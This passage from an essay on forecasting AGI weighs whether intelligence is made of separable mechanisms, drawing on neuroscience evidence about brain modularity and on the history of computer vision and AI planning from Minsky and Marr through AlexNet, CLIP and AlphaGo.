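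Davidson's overall estimates also include models based on the number of researchers and the amount of computation, both of which were growing fast. His summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. He meant these as starting points and deliberately left out how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, so they are not a forecast for someone who has seen the systems built since 2020.

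### What each position implies

The three positions lead to different forecasts mainly because they assume different dependencies among the items. In the table, each item or shared advance has an average wait of four years unless the entry gives another figure.

| Position | Shape of progress | What sets the date | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many mechanisms (Minsky) | Capabilities arrive separately. Parallel work brings many early successes and a long wait for the last few, and combining the parts takes further work. | The hardest mechanism, the number of teams and the time needed to make the parts work together | 400 years in sequence or 21 in parallel, before any work on combining 100 parts |
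| One general learning method (Sutton) | Many capabilities improve together, and several may pass the human level at about the same time. | The scale and data that the most demanding capability needs | 4 years if everything depends on one advance, or 10 if the hardest capability needs a thousandfold increase in scale that doubles yearly |
| A general learner with missing parts (Karpathy, LeCun) | Most capabilities improve together while a few gaps remain. Filling one gap may improve many tasks at once. | The slowest missing part, and whether work on it can start before the others are ready | 10 years for six parts in parallel, or 41 if one of them has an average wait of 40 years |

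## Is the human brain made of separable parts?

A forecast based on counting mechanisms depends on whether the mechanisms are independent. The human brain is the only generally intelligent system in which researchers can test this. If its abilities rely on separate parts, an injury should sometimes remove one ability and spare the rest, and scans should show different regions active during different tasks.

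### Injuries that remove one ability

After several strokes, a patient known as W.J. could no longer recognise people's faces, although he could still recognise objects. He later took up sheep farming. In 1993 the psychologists Jane McNeil and Elizabeth Warrington reported that he was better at recognising sheep's faces than people's.

W.J.'s case alone doesn't show that faces have their own mechanism. Human faces all share one layout, so telling them apart may just be the hardest task for a general recognition system, and a damaged system would probably fail at its hardest task first. But another patient, C.K., had the opposite problem. After a head injury he could barely read and failed to recognise many ordinary objects, yet Morris Moscovitch and colleagues found in 1997 that he recognised upright faces normally. In Arcimboldo's portraits, which are composed of fruit and vegetables, he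 saw the faces but not the vegetables.

Some patients can no longer recognize faces but still recognize objects, and others have the reverse problem. If faces were just harder to recognize than objects, nobody should lose the ability to recognize objects and still recognize faces. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, and it is their best evidence that two abilities depend on at least partly different machinery.

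It does not prove that each ability has its own module. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a neural network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage in another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, although neither place was dedicated to either kind. Brain injuries also rarely follow the boundaries of a function. Steeves et al. (2006) note that patients who can't recognise faces typically have damage in the lower back part of both sides of the brain, and that the extent of the damage presumably determines whether they also have trouble with objects.

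### The face area

Functional MRI lets researchers look for specialised parts in healthy people by tracking blood flow, which rises where the brain is active. For *The Fusiform Face Area* (1997), Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned 15 people as they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch on the underside of the brain responded significantly more to faces than to objects.

That difference could have many causes, so the researchers located the patch in each person and ran further comparisons. The patch responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, which suggests it wasn't reacting just to light and dark shapes. It also responded more to faces than to houses or hands, so seeing many examples of one category or seeing a body part wasn't enough to produce as strong a response.

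*Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) reports that dozens of studies had tested the area by then. Cartoon faces and cat faces also activated it, as did imagining a face with one's own eyes closed. In scans with high enough resolution, no other object had produced more than half the response that faces did. The response was also stronger on trials where people spotted or identified a face than on trials where they failed to.

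Kanwisher describes similar regions for places and for bodies. The place region responds as strongly to an empty room as to a furnished one, which suggests that it registers the layout of the space. Rebecca Saxe found another region that responds when people read about what someone believes, but not when they read about that person's appearance or hunger.

The brain would look very much like a bag of tricks if it had a separate region for every familiar category. Kanwisher and Paul Downing tested this by screening 20 categories, including snakes, tools, food, cars and musical instruments. They again found regions for faces, places and bodies, but none for any other category. They could have missed a smaller or weaker region, but most object recognition seems to rely on the same machinery for many categories.

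Kanwisher worried that researchers were finding only the regions they expected. The regions for faces and places resemble two of the mental faculties that Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, had proposed two centuries earlier without real evidence. Her group therefore gave an algorithm the responses of many points in the brain to eight categories of picture, but no information about which points were neighbours. The five strongest patterns it found included ones specific to faces, places and bodies.

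Some psychologists think the face area is specialised for distinguishing between similar members of any category a person knows well, rather than for faces in particular. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* cites studies that link expertise in cars, birds, chess and "greebles", a family of artificial objects, to stronger responses in this area. Kanwisher rejects this account. Greebles may instead activate the area because they look like faces, a possibility considered in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result*. If the expertise account is right, one mechanism serves many categories, and the brain has fewer separate tricks than it would if each category had its own.

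A region can also be useful mainly for faces while processing every image the same way. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) trained neural networks to predict how different brain regions respond to pictures. The network fitted to the face area was the best at identifying faces, though it was trained only to match brain activity.

### Language and reasoning

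For years, averaging brain scans across people produced much of the apparent overlap between the regions used for language and those used for many other kinds of thinking. Suppose language uses one spot in every person and arithmetic uses the spot next to it, but the positions of both vary slightly from person to person. The average will show a single blurred area that responds to both.

In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located the language regions in each person separately and found that they responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working memory, music or tasks that require people to suppress a habitual answer. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) then found that Broca's area, which doctors have associated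 with speech since 1861, contains both language-selective regions and regions that respond to many kinds of task.

Logic is a harder test, since people often reason in words. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, Kean et al. (2026) scanned 29 healthy adults as they worked on deductive problems, such as judging whether a conclusion follows, and inductive ones, such as finding a hidden rule. Neither kind engaged the language network. The team also found that logic was intact in people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage.

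Other patients seem to contradict this. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes results on a card-sorting test in which people must work out the sorting rule themselves. About 70 per cent of patients found at least two of the six categories, but none of them had severe language impairment. Patients whose main problem was grammar often did well.

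These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. A stroke that destroys comprehension often damages nearby regions too, so a patient can lose two separate abilities at once. A patient who loses language but keeps logic is much harder to explain if both relied on the same tissue. The failures could still mean that understanding words helps with some kinds of problem.

Activity in a brain region during a task doesn't show that the region is necessary for the task. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that healthy people's language regions respond when they judge what is happening in a picture. The researchers also tested two people whose strokes had destroyed much of this network. Neither could name a single picture aloud, but both could still understand pictured events. Counting the regions that are active during a task can therefore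 overestimate how many are necessary for it.

### Regions that work on almost anything hard

The neuroscientist John Duncan gave the name "multiple-demand network" to a set of regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. Averaging across people could also have produced this overlap between tasks, so Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher looked for it within individuals in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013).

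The researchers used one task to locate the regions in 40 people, then measured the same regions during six other tasks, with 13 to 16 people doing each. Every task had an easy and a hard version. In one, people remembered either four or eight positions on a grid. In another, they added smaller or larger numbers. In the Stroop task, they named the colour a word was printed in, which is harder when the word names a different colour.

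Most of the 18 regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. Comparison regions at the tips of the temporal lobes did not. The tasks therefore activated overlapping regions, at least at the scanner's resolution. Each point it measured covered about 18 cubic millimetres, enough for hundreds of thousands of neurons, and different neurons within a point could have handled different tasks. Recordings from monkeys make this less likely, since many single neurons in these areas change what they respond to when the task changes.

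In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and a colleague studied 80 patients with brain damage to test whether people need the multiple-demand network. The amount of damage to that network predicted how much worse patients did on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network predicted how much trouble they had producing words.

The multiple-demand network helps with many kinds of problem, so it is not a trick. Minsky's theory allows for such a part, since his managers also work across many tasks. But anyone who tried to describe a mind as a list of specialised abilities would leave this network out.

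The network does not handle all human reasoning either. Kean et al. found that it responded during induction but not deduction. According to the McGovern Institute, this surprised researchers who had expected it to matter for both. A 2025 preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, reports a separate group of frontal areas that respond during both. If other laboratories confirm this, even quite abstract thinking has specialised brain areas.

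### One circuit throughout the cortex

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle thought that different regions of the cortex share a common design. In 1957 he reported that when he pushed an electrode straight down through a cat's touch cortex, the neurons along its path tended to respond to the same kind of touch on much the same part of the body. By 1978 he was arguing that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit in vertical columns. On this view, a patch of cortex deals with vision or touch because of what it connects to, and its internal workings are much the same as those of any other patch.

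Neuron counts gave him some support. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell found roughly equal numbers of neurons beneath equal areas of cortex in five species, from mice to humans. The exception was the primary visual cortex of monkeys and humans, which had more than twice as many. Other researchers have since disputed the counts, and cortical areas differ visibly in their layers and cell types. Calling the cortex uniform is therefore an exaggeration, although its areas are clearly variations on one plan.

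The ferret experiments tested the hypothesis more directly. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets, destroying some of the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end. They also cut off sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

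In 2000 Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that neurons in the rewired cortex responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do. Neurons that responded to similar angles lay near each other, though their map was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested what the animals could see. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal side of the brain would receive the signal. When the experimenters moved the lights so that only the rewired side received the signal, the ferrets still went to the light spout. They could also make out stripes with the rewired side, although less sharply than normal ferrets can.

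Jacob Cannell, who cites this work in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, suggests that crude surgery may explain the poorer vision. Another possibility is that auditory cortex starts out somewhat better suited to sound. The experiments also exchanged one sense for another in very young animals, so they don't show that any part of the brain can learn any function.

People born blind provide similar evidence without surgery. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that reading Braille activated the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age. The following year, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted that cortex with magnetic pulses, and blind readers made more mistakes. The same pulses did not impair sighted people reading raised letters by touch. A blind woman who had read Braille since childhood lost the ability after strokes on both sides of her visual cortex,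 which suggests that her reading had come to depend on that area. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that the visual cortex of people born blind even responds to spoken sentences.

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that researchers had read too much into such findings. They proposed that the loss of a sense strengthens inputs and abilities the cortex already had, rather than giving it a new function. This would explain the results without an all-purpose circuit, because everyone's visual cortex already receives some information from the other senses. It would also mean that an area's existing connections limit what it can learn.

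### Fodor's division between perception and thought

Jerry Fodor accepted modules for perception but not for thinking in general. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that "input systems", which include vision and the understanding of speech, work quickly and automatically and can't use most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions, and one line looks longer even after the viewer has measured both.

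Fodor thought that deciding what to believe works differently, because any belief may bear on any other. A detective who suspects the gardener might change her mind after remembering a railway timetable, a rainstorm or a remark about a dog, and nobody could have said in advance which of these would matter. She also has to judge how well each explanation fits with everything else she believes, which a module with access to only a small store of information couldn't do. Fodor concluded that psychologists could hope to explain the modules but had made almost no progress on central reasoning.

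Cosmides and Tooby instead described the whole mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". Others who hold that the whole mind is modular, such as Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers, have answered Fodor in two ways. First, they say he overestimated ordinary thinking. People consider whatever comes to mind, stop when an answer seems good enough, and often miss a relevant fact they know. Scientists do connect distant subjects, but this takes many people many years. Second, they say modules can pass their results to one another. Any belief might then influence any other through a chain of modules, even though no single module has access to them all.

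Both points are reasonable, but the second changes what "module" means. Fodor's modules had no access to most of a person's knowledge, while Carruthers requires mainly that a module have a particular function. The looser definition makes it much easier to call the whole mind modular, but the claim then predicts less.

Brain scans can't settle this argument because they show where activity occurs but not which beliefs a process can use. The multiple-demand network fits Fodor's picture of a general-purpose central system. Saxe's region for thinking about beliefs and the proposed network for formal reasoning fit it less well. But either could be specialised for one kind of thinking and still use anything a person knows.

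### Specialised parts that learning produces

Learning can produce specialised parts, so much of the evidence for such parts is compatible with the evidence for a common learning mechanism. Reading is the clearest example. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, which is probably too short a time for a brain region for reading to have evolved. Yet Kanwisher's group found such a region in most of the readers they scanned. It is about a tenth the size of the face area and responds several times more strongly to words than to line drawings.

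Experience determines which scripts the region responds to. Hebrew produced a weak response in people who couldn't read it and a strong one in people who could. Kanwisher also cites a study of illiterate Chinese adults in whom the region began to respond specifically to written characters after several months of reading lessons.

The reading region lies in much the same place in different people. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't rely on a genetic plan for the region. They scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. The connections in a child's brain at five predicted where the reading region would appear. This helps with the objection Cannell could not fully answer, that the same regions do the same jobs in almost everyone. If everyone starts with similar connections, similar experience can produce specialised regions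 in similar places.

In 2010 Kanwisher leaned towards a larger role for genes in face recognition. Identical twins resemble each other more in face recognition than fraternal twins do, and baby monkeys that had never seen a face could still tell faces apart. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face patches, although they did develop patches for hands. Genes may therefore be enough to begin processing faces, but a normal face region needs experience to develop.

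Artificial neural networks let researchers separate these influences, because researchers know what they built in. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to identify faces and others to recognise objects. Each kind did badly at the other task. Networks they trained on both tasks could have used the same units throughout, but developed largely separate sets for faces and objects. When the researchers switched off the units that mattered most for one task, performance on the other suffered much less.

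The early layers still served both tasks, and the separation appeared in the later ones. Kanwisher, who worked on the study, said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that "we didn't build anything face-ish into our network." The separation developed during training because separate parts worked better. Networks trained on other visual categories also developed separate parts, to varying degrees.

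Tamura (2024) found something similar in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*. He gave a network parallel channels with random starting values, and in most runs colour ended up in one channel and shape in another. *A tale of two lexica* extends the argument to how the brain represents words.

Such networks can also reproduce some human quirks. People are worse at recognising upside-down faces and faces from groups they rarely see. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (2026), researchers trained networks on increasing numbers of upright faces from one group. The networks got better at those faces but remained poor at upside-down faces and faces from other groups. Experience can therefore be enough to produce the pattern, though human infants may not acquire it through experience alone.

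Some selectivity appears even without training. Song, Baek and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths of a standard vision network and showed it pictures of faces and 15 other classes (*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, 2020). Some units responded selectively to faces. A face-selective cell in a newborn animal is therefore weak evidence for a detailed genetic plan, because a fairly random network may contain a few such cells by chance.

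### Why the brain does not determine the design

Minsky was right that the adult brain contains specialised parts. But he also treated them as separate things for engineers to work out and build, which the evidence from the brain supports much less. Some brain regions work on many kinds of problem, and experience can build a specialised region for a skill as recent as reading. In Dobs's network, a single training procedure produced separate parts for faces and objects, though an observer who found them might have concluded that someone had designed each one.

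Evidence for a common circuit doesn't settle the question in favour of one learning method either. Even if Mountcastle was right, engineers would still have to find a learning method that does what the cortex does. The cortex also depends on older, quite different-looking structures that it may not be able to replace. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still talk, reason and learn new movements, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He lived for another 55 years, and the rest of his brain never compensated for the loss.

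A forecaster can usefully distinguish specialised parts that a general learner can develop from parts it needs from the start. Face recognition and reading seem to be mostly things a general learner can develop, so counting them as separate engineering projects would make AGI look further away than it is. Molaison's case suggests that lasting memory in people depends on a part they need from the start. This fits Karpathy's search for a counterpart to the hippocampus, although a machine could use an external store instead.

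## How vision and planning were replicated

A general learner can develop specialised parts, as the brain develops a region for reading, but the first AI researchers had a list of problems and no general learner. Vision and planning both fall under headings in an early version of that list, and engineers have since built systems that match people at large parts of both. The history of these two capabilities is therefore a fair test of whether capabilities arrive one at a time.

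### Minsky's five areas

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) divided the work of making computers solve hard problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He organised these around search rather than treating them as five separate projects. A machine that can check a proposed answer can solve a problem by trying every possible answer, but this usually takes far too long, as it does in chess.

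Pattern recognition, learning and planning all reduce the amount of searching a machine has to do. A machine can recognise what kind of problem it has and try only the methods that suit that kind. Learning lets it start with whatever worked before, and planning lets it replace one huge search with several small ones. Induction was a looser heading for broader ideas about how a machine might become intelligent.

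Minsky gave an example of how much planning can save. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and there are 10 choices at each step, so a blind search could need $10^{20}$ trials. If the machine first finds four evenly spaced subgoals along the way, it has five searches of four steps each:

$$5 \times 10^4 = 50{,}000 \text{ trials}$$

But the machine will probably need pattern recognition or learning to find those subgoals, so the areas on the list depended on each other from the start.

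Minsky already doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough. His example was hill-climbing, making small changes and keeping the ones that improve the result. He objected that in really hard problems most small changes make no difference, so trying them doesn't show which direction leads to improvement.

Developers now train neural networks by a form of hill-climbing, changing each connection strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Minsky's objection still applies when rewards are rare, as Karpathy found with his web-browsing agent. Researchers got around this problem partly by training networks on a different measure of success, how well they predict text. This mostly avoids the problem because a small change to the network usually makes the next word slightly more or less probable.

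### The Summer Vision Project

According to a popular story, Minsky told an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to spend the summer of 1966 connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw. People tell the story to show how badly AI's pioneers underestimated the difficulty of vision.

The plan was more limited than that. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) made Sussman the coordinator but named ten other people. In July they were to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August they were to move on to objects with more complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

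In *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, Turk (2016) recalls attending a class where Minsky said the group had not been so naive. According to Minsky, the project had one specific goal, and Sussman was in charge because the group wanted a fresh perspective. Minsky had an obvious reason to remember it that way, but the memo supports him on the main point.

The plan was still optimistic, since the group hoped to progress from bricks to cups in about two months. Leslie Lamport, one of the ten, later became famous for his work on distributed computing. In *Summer Vision Programs* he says the document that records his programs from that summer is of no technical interest. Richard Szeliski writes in his computer vision textbook that early AI researchers expected perception to be easier than logic and planning.

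Papert chose vision partly because the group could divide it into sub-problems and "work independently" on them. He applied the decomposition view within a single capability. One person would measure colour and texture, another would propose regions, others would trace outlines and describe curves, and a final group would match the descriptions to known objects.

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) reported that they could no longer separate programs cleanly into pattern recognition, learning, planning and the other traditional parts. Earlier vision programs had typically worked in five stages: record the brightness at each point, sharpen the contours, find edges, group the edges into objects, and name the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next. Researchers usually responded by improving the stages separately,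 but the results were never satisfactory in real conditions.

Minsky and Papert wanted the later stages to be able to recheck the results of the earlier ones. Their student A. K. Griffith had built a small version of this. His line-finder often missed real lines but seldom reported false ones. Another program checked whether the lines enclosed reasonable shapes and, if not, listed the places where a line was probably missing. The system then searched those places again with a slower, more careful test.

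They also described how a single clue could affect the whole system. If a line fades gradually as the program follows it, the line may be a reflection on a smooth, shiny surface. That could help identify the object, which could change how the robot's hand should pick it up. A programmer working only on finding lines would have had no reason to keep that clue.

### Marr's three stages

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to MIT in the 1970s, went back to separate stages. He argued that evolution or an engineer can improve a large system only if its parts are nearly independent, because otherwise fixing one part will upset many others. His book *Vision* came out in 1982, two years after his death.

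Marr's first stage finds edges and other simple features. He and his colleague Ellen Hildreth looked for places where brightness changes fastest. Suppose a row of points has these brightness values:

$$10,\ 10,\ 10,\ 50,\ 90,\ 90,\ 90$$

The differences in brightness between neighbouring points are 0, 0, 40, 40, 0 and 0. The differences between those are 0, 40, 0, −40 and 0. These second differences go from positive to negative at the point with brightness 50, which is the middle of the edge. Marr and Hildreth blurred the picture first so that small specks would not count as edges.

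The next stage estimates how far away each visible surface is and which way it tilts, using clues such as the slight difference between what the two eyes see. Marr called the result a 2½-D sketch, because it includes depth but leaves out the far side of every object. The last stage builds a full three-dimensional model from simple shapes such as cylinders. An arm might be one cylinder for the upper arm and another for the forearm. This model describes the object's shape independently of the viewpoint, so it should match the same object seen from any side.

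Programs rarely recovered a reliable set of cylinders from an ordinary photograph, because shadows and patterned cloth produce edges that don't belong to an object's shape. By the 2000s many researchers had stopped trying to build the full model and were designing better features instead. One popular method divided a picture into small cells and counted how many edges in each cell ran in each direction. A program then learned to decide from those counts whether the picture contained, say, a pedestrian. This decision was the only part the program learned, since people had designed the features.

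### Features that a network learns

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

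AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. A filter is a short list of weights. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the brightness values underneath and adds up the results. If the filter $(-1, 0, 1)$ slides along Marr's row of seven points, it gives:

$$0,\ 40,\ 80,\ 40,\ 0$$

The largest value marks the edge. An engineer could have chosen those weights by hand, but AlexNet's developers started with random weights and let training change them. For each weight $w$, training measures how the error $L$ would change if $w$ changed slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

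$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many such steps, a lot of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, and others responded to patches of colour. Training had produced something like Marr's first stage, though nobody had told the network to compute that stage, a depth map or a set of cylinders. Later work found that successively deeper layers of such networks respond to textures, parts such as wheels, and whole objects.

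Training also dealt with the problem that had made the staged programs at MIT fail. It adjusts every layer to reduce the same final error, so the early filters come to produce output that the later layers can use, and the later layers adapt to errors in that output. Minsky and Papert had been trying to coordinate the stages in this way by hand.

Computers soon matched human accuracy at recognising objects, which is the usual standard for calling a capability replicated. In 2014 Karpathy, then a student at Stanford, labelled 1,500 of the test photographs himself to see how well a person could do, and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The next year a Microsoft network had an error rate of 3.6 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the categories include about 120 breeds of dog, many of which most people cannot tell apart.

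Vision researchers had help from outside their field. Convolutional networks came from work on vision, but the training procedure was general, and the graphics cards that AlexNet ran on were made for computer games. At about the same time, deep networks were beating older methods of speech recognition, which is part of the history Sutton drew on. Researchers used the same general method for both capabilities but trained a separate network for each, because AlexNet, which was trained on photographs, was no use for speech.

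Within vision, one trained network was already useful for several tasks. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to locate objects in pictures. Its score on a standard test was more than 30 per cent higher than the previous best, although the test had relatively few labelled examples.

### One network for pictures and text

Convolutional networks still had a built-in assumption that the same filters are useful everywhere in a picture, which Brooks had pointed out in his reply to Sutton. In 2020, researchers at Google tested how much this assumption mattered by training a transformer on pictures.

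The Vision Transformer cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 in all. Each pixel has three colour values, so each square becomes a list of $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers, which the model processes much as it would a word. Attention then lets the model use information from any square when it processes another.

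This network did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when the team trained it on ImageNet alone, but better when they first trained it on about 300 million pictures. The built-in assumption was therefore a useful substitute for data, and enough data made it unnecessary. This partly answers Brooks, since some human knowledge about vision was helpful but not essential.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which links pictures to language. Its developers trained one network on pictures and another on text, using 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture and its caption would produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It matched the accuracy of a well-known 2015 network on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled photographs.

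Large language models now commonly take image patches and words in one sequence, so the same weights process both. Many still use a separate component to prepare the image, which does little for anything but vision. Most of the rest of the model is shared across reading, coding and vision.

### Where models still fail at seeing

Models that process images and language in one network are still better at some visual tasks than others. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 388 questions that rely on skills children develop early, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting the odd one out. Adults scored 94.1 per cent. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, and in a smaller pilot test it was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. On one line-connecting task, it scored 13.2 per cent and people scored 89.5 per cent.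 The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* adds that no model scored above 20.5 per cent at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, while people scored 100 per cent.

Some of this may come from having to answer in words. A person solving a maze usually draws the route. Chen and colleagues let image-generating models draw their answers. The results were promising for tracing lines and telling similar things apart, but the models were still unreliable.

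The best models have improved since January, but they still fail at simple visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question went into the test only after three people had independently answered it correctly. Models had three attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. Even so, the highest score was 65.6 per cent, by GPT-6 Astra, which scored 83.4 per cent at distinguishing fine details but only 27.5 per cent at counting.

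These figures exaggerate the problem, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. If a model could read 95 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, it would still score poorly on a test built mostly from the other 5 per cent. The test is better for comparing models and finding their weak spots. For example, Astra scored more than twice as high at counting as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 10.7 per cent under the same settings.

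Results on other tests are also uneven. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) covers visual illusions and pictures with something wrong in them. The best commercial models matched people on some parts but were well behind overall. A few open models did worse than a baseline that answered without seeing the pictures. *KidVis* (2026), which compares 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds, reports that basic vision did not steadily improve with model size.

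That last result counts against the view that scale alone will fill every gap. A plausible explanation is that captions seldom mention what these tests cover. People write "a bowl of cherries", not "a bowl of 43 cherries, 6 of them partly hidden", so a model can become very good at matching pictures to captions without learning to count. If so, different training data would fix the weakness without a new mechanism, but someone would still have to notice the weakness and collect the data.

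A forecaster who treated "vision" as a single capability would have trouble deciding when AI had replicated it. AI systems passed Karpathy's score for object recognition on ImageNet in 2015, but they were still far below human level at counting in late 2026. Su and colleagues divide seeing into 21 abilities, and a longer list would probably reveal more gaps.

### Means-ends analysis and STRIPS

AI planning began with rules that people wrote. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver around means-ends analysis, a method they thought people also used. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't take the action yet, it makes the missing condition a new goal and repeats the process.

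For example, in one puzzle, blocks A and B are on a table, block C is on A, and the goal is to put A on B.

1. The difference is that A is not on B. The action that removes this difference is to put A on B.
2. A hand can pick up A only if nothing is on it, and C is on it. Clearing A becomes the new goal.
3. The action that clears A is to move C to the table. Nothing is on C, so the program can do this at once.
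4. Now A is clear, and the program puts it on B.

The method was general, but for every new kind of problem people had to supply the actions and the table that linked them to differences. Minsky and Papert thought this work had made substantial progress in managing subgoals but much less in other parts of problem-solving, such as describing a situation or drawing conclusions from it.

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at the Stanford Research Institute, gave actions a standard form in a planner called STRIPS. They wrote it for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Each action, or operator, has three lists. For putting A on B when A is on the table, they would be:

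| Part of the operator | Contents |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | A is on the table; A is clear; B is clear |
| Add list | A is on B |
| Delete list | A is on the table; B is clear |

To predict the result of an action, the planner removes everything on the delete list from its description of the world and puts in everything on the add list. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, the next set is:

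$$s' = (s \setminus \text{delete}) \cup \text{add}$$

Everything else stays the same. Without this rule, a programmer would have to state that moving A doesn't change the colour of C, the position of the door, and so on without end.

A planner that took its goals one at a time could fail on even tiny problems. Suppose C is again on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner starts with getting A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, A is at the bottom of the stack, and the planner has to take everything apart to reach it. The right plan is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B, which requires switching between the two goals partway through.

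Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after the student who coordinated the Summer Vision Project and later wrote his doctoral thesis on a program that solved block problems. As with vision, a programmer could divide the planning problem into parts, but the parts interfered with each other.

Terry Winograd, another MIT student, connected a planner to a program that understood typed English. In a demonstration from July 1970, the program moved simulated blocks and could explain its actions by going back through its subgoals. When the user asked why it had picked up a small pyramid, it answered that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. In response to further questions, it said that it had done that to clear a red cube, that it had cleared the cube to build a stack, and that it had built the stack because the user asked for one. Minsky and Papert warned that the program would do much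 worse if the user changed the subject, and that the short demonstration used most of its vocabulary.

Planners kept improving as specialised programs. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements on a table, five have 501 and ten have about 59 million, so a planner needs some way to judge which arrangements are close to the goal. From the late 1990s, many planners estimated the distance to the goal by ignoring the delete lists. They counted the actions needed if no action ever undid anything, which is much easier to calculate than the number actually needed. This heuristic, a rule that often works but isn't guaranteed to, helps with many planning problems but not with vision or speech.

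### Tree search with learned judgement

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined vision and planning to play Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, far more than in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaGo's developers used convolutional networks and gave them the 19-by-19 board as if it were a small picture. One network estimated which moves a strong player would consider, and another estimated who was likely to win from a given position. They trained the move network on about 30 million positions from human games and then improved it by having the program play against versions of itself.

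The program still searched. It explored a tree of possible moves, and at each point it followed the move with the highest value of:

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the move's average result in the search so far, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1 and there are two moves. The first has an average result of 0.55 after 99 tries and a probability of 0.5, so its value is about 0.60. The second has an average of 0.50 after 9 tries and a probability of 0.3, so its value is about 0.81, and the program tries it next. The formula favours moves that have done well, have a high probability, or have rarely been tried.

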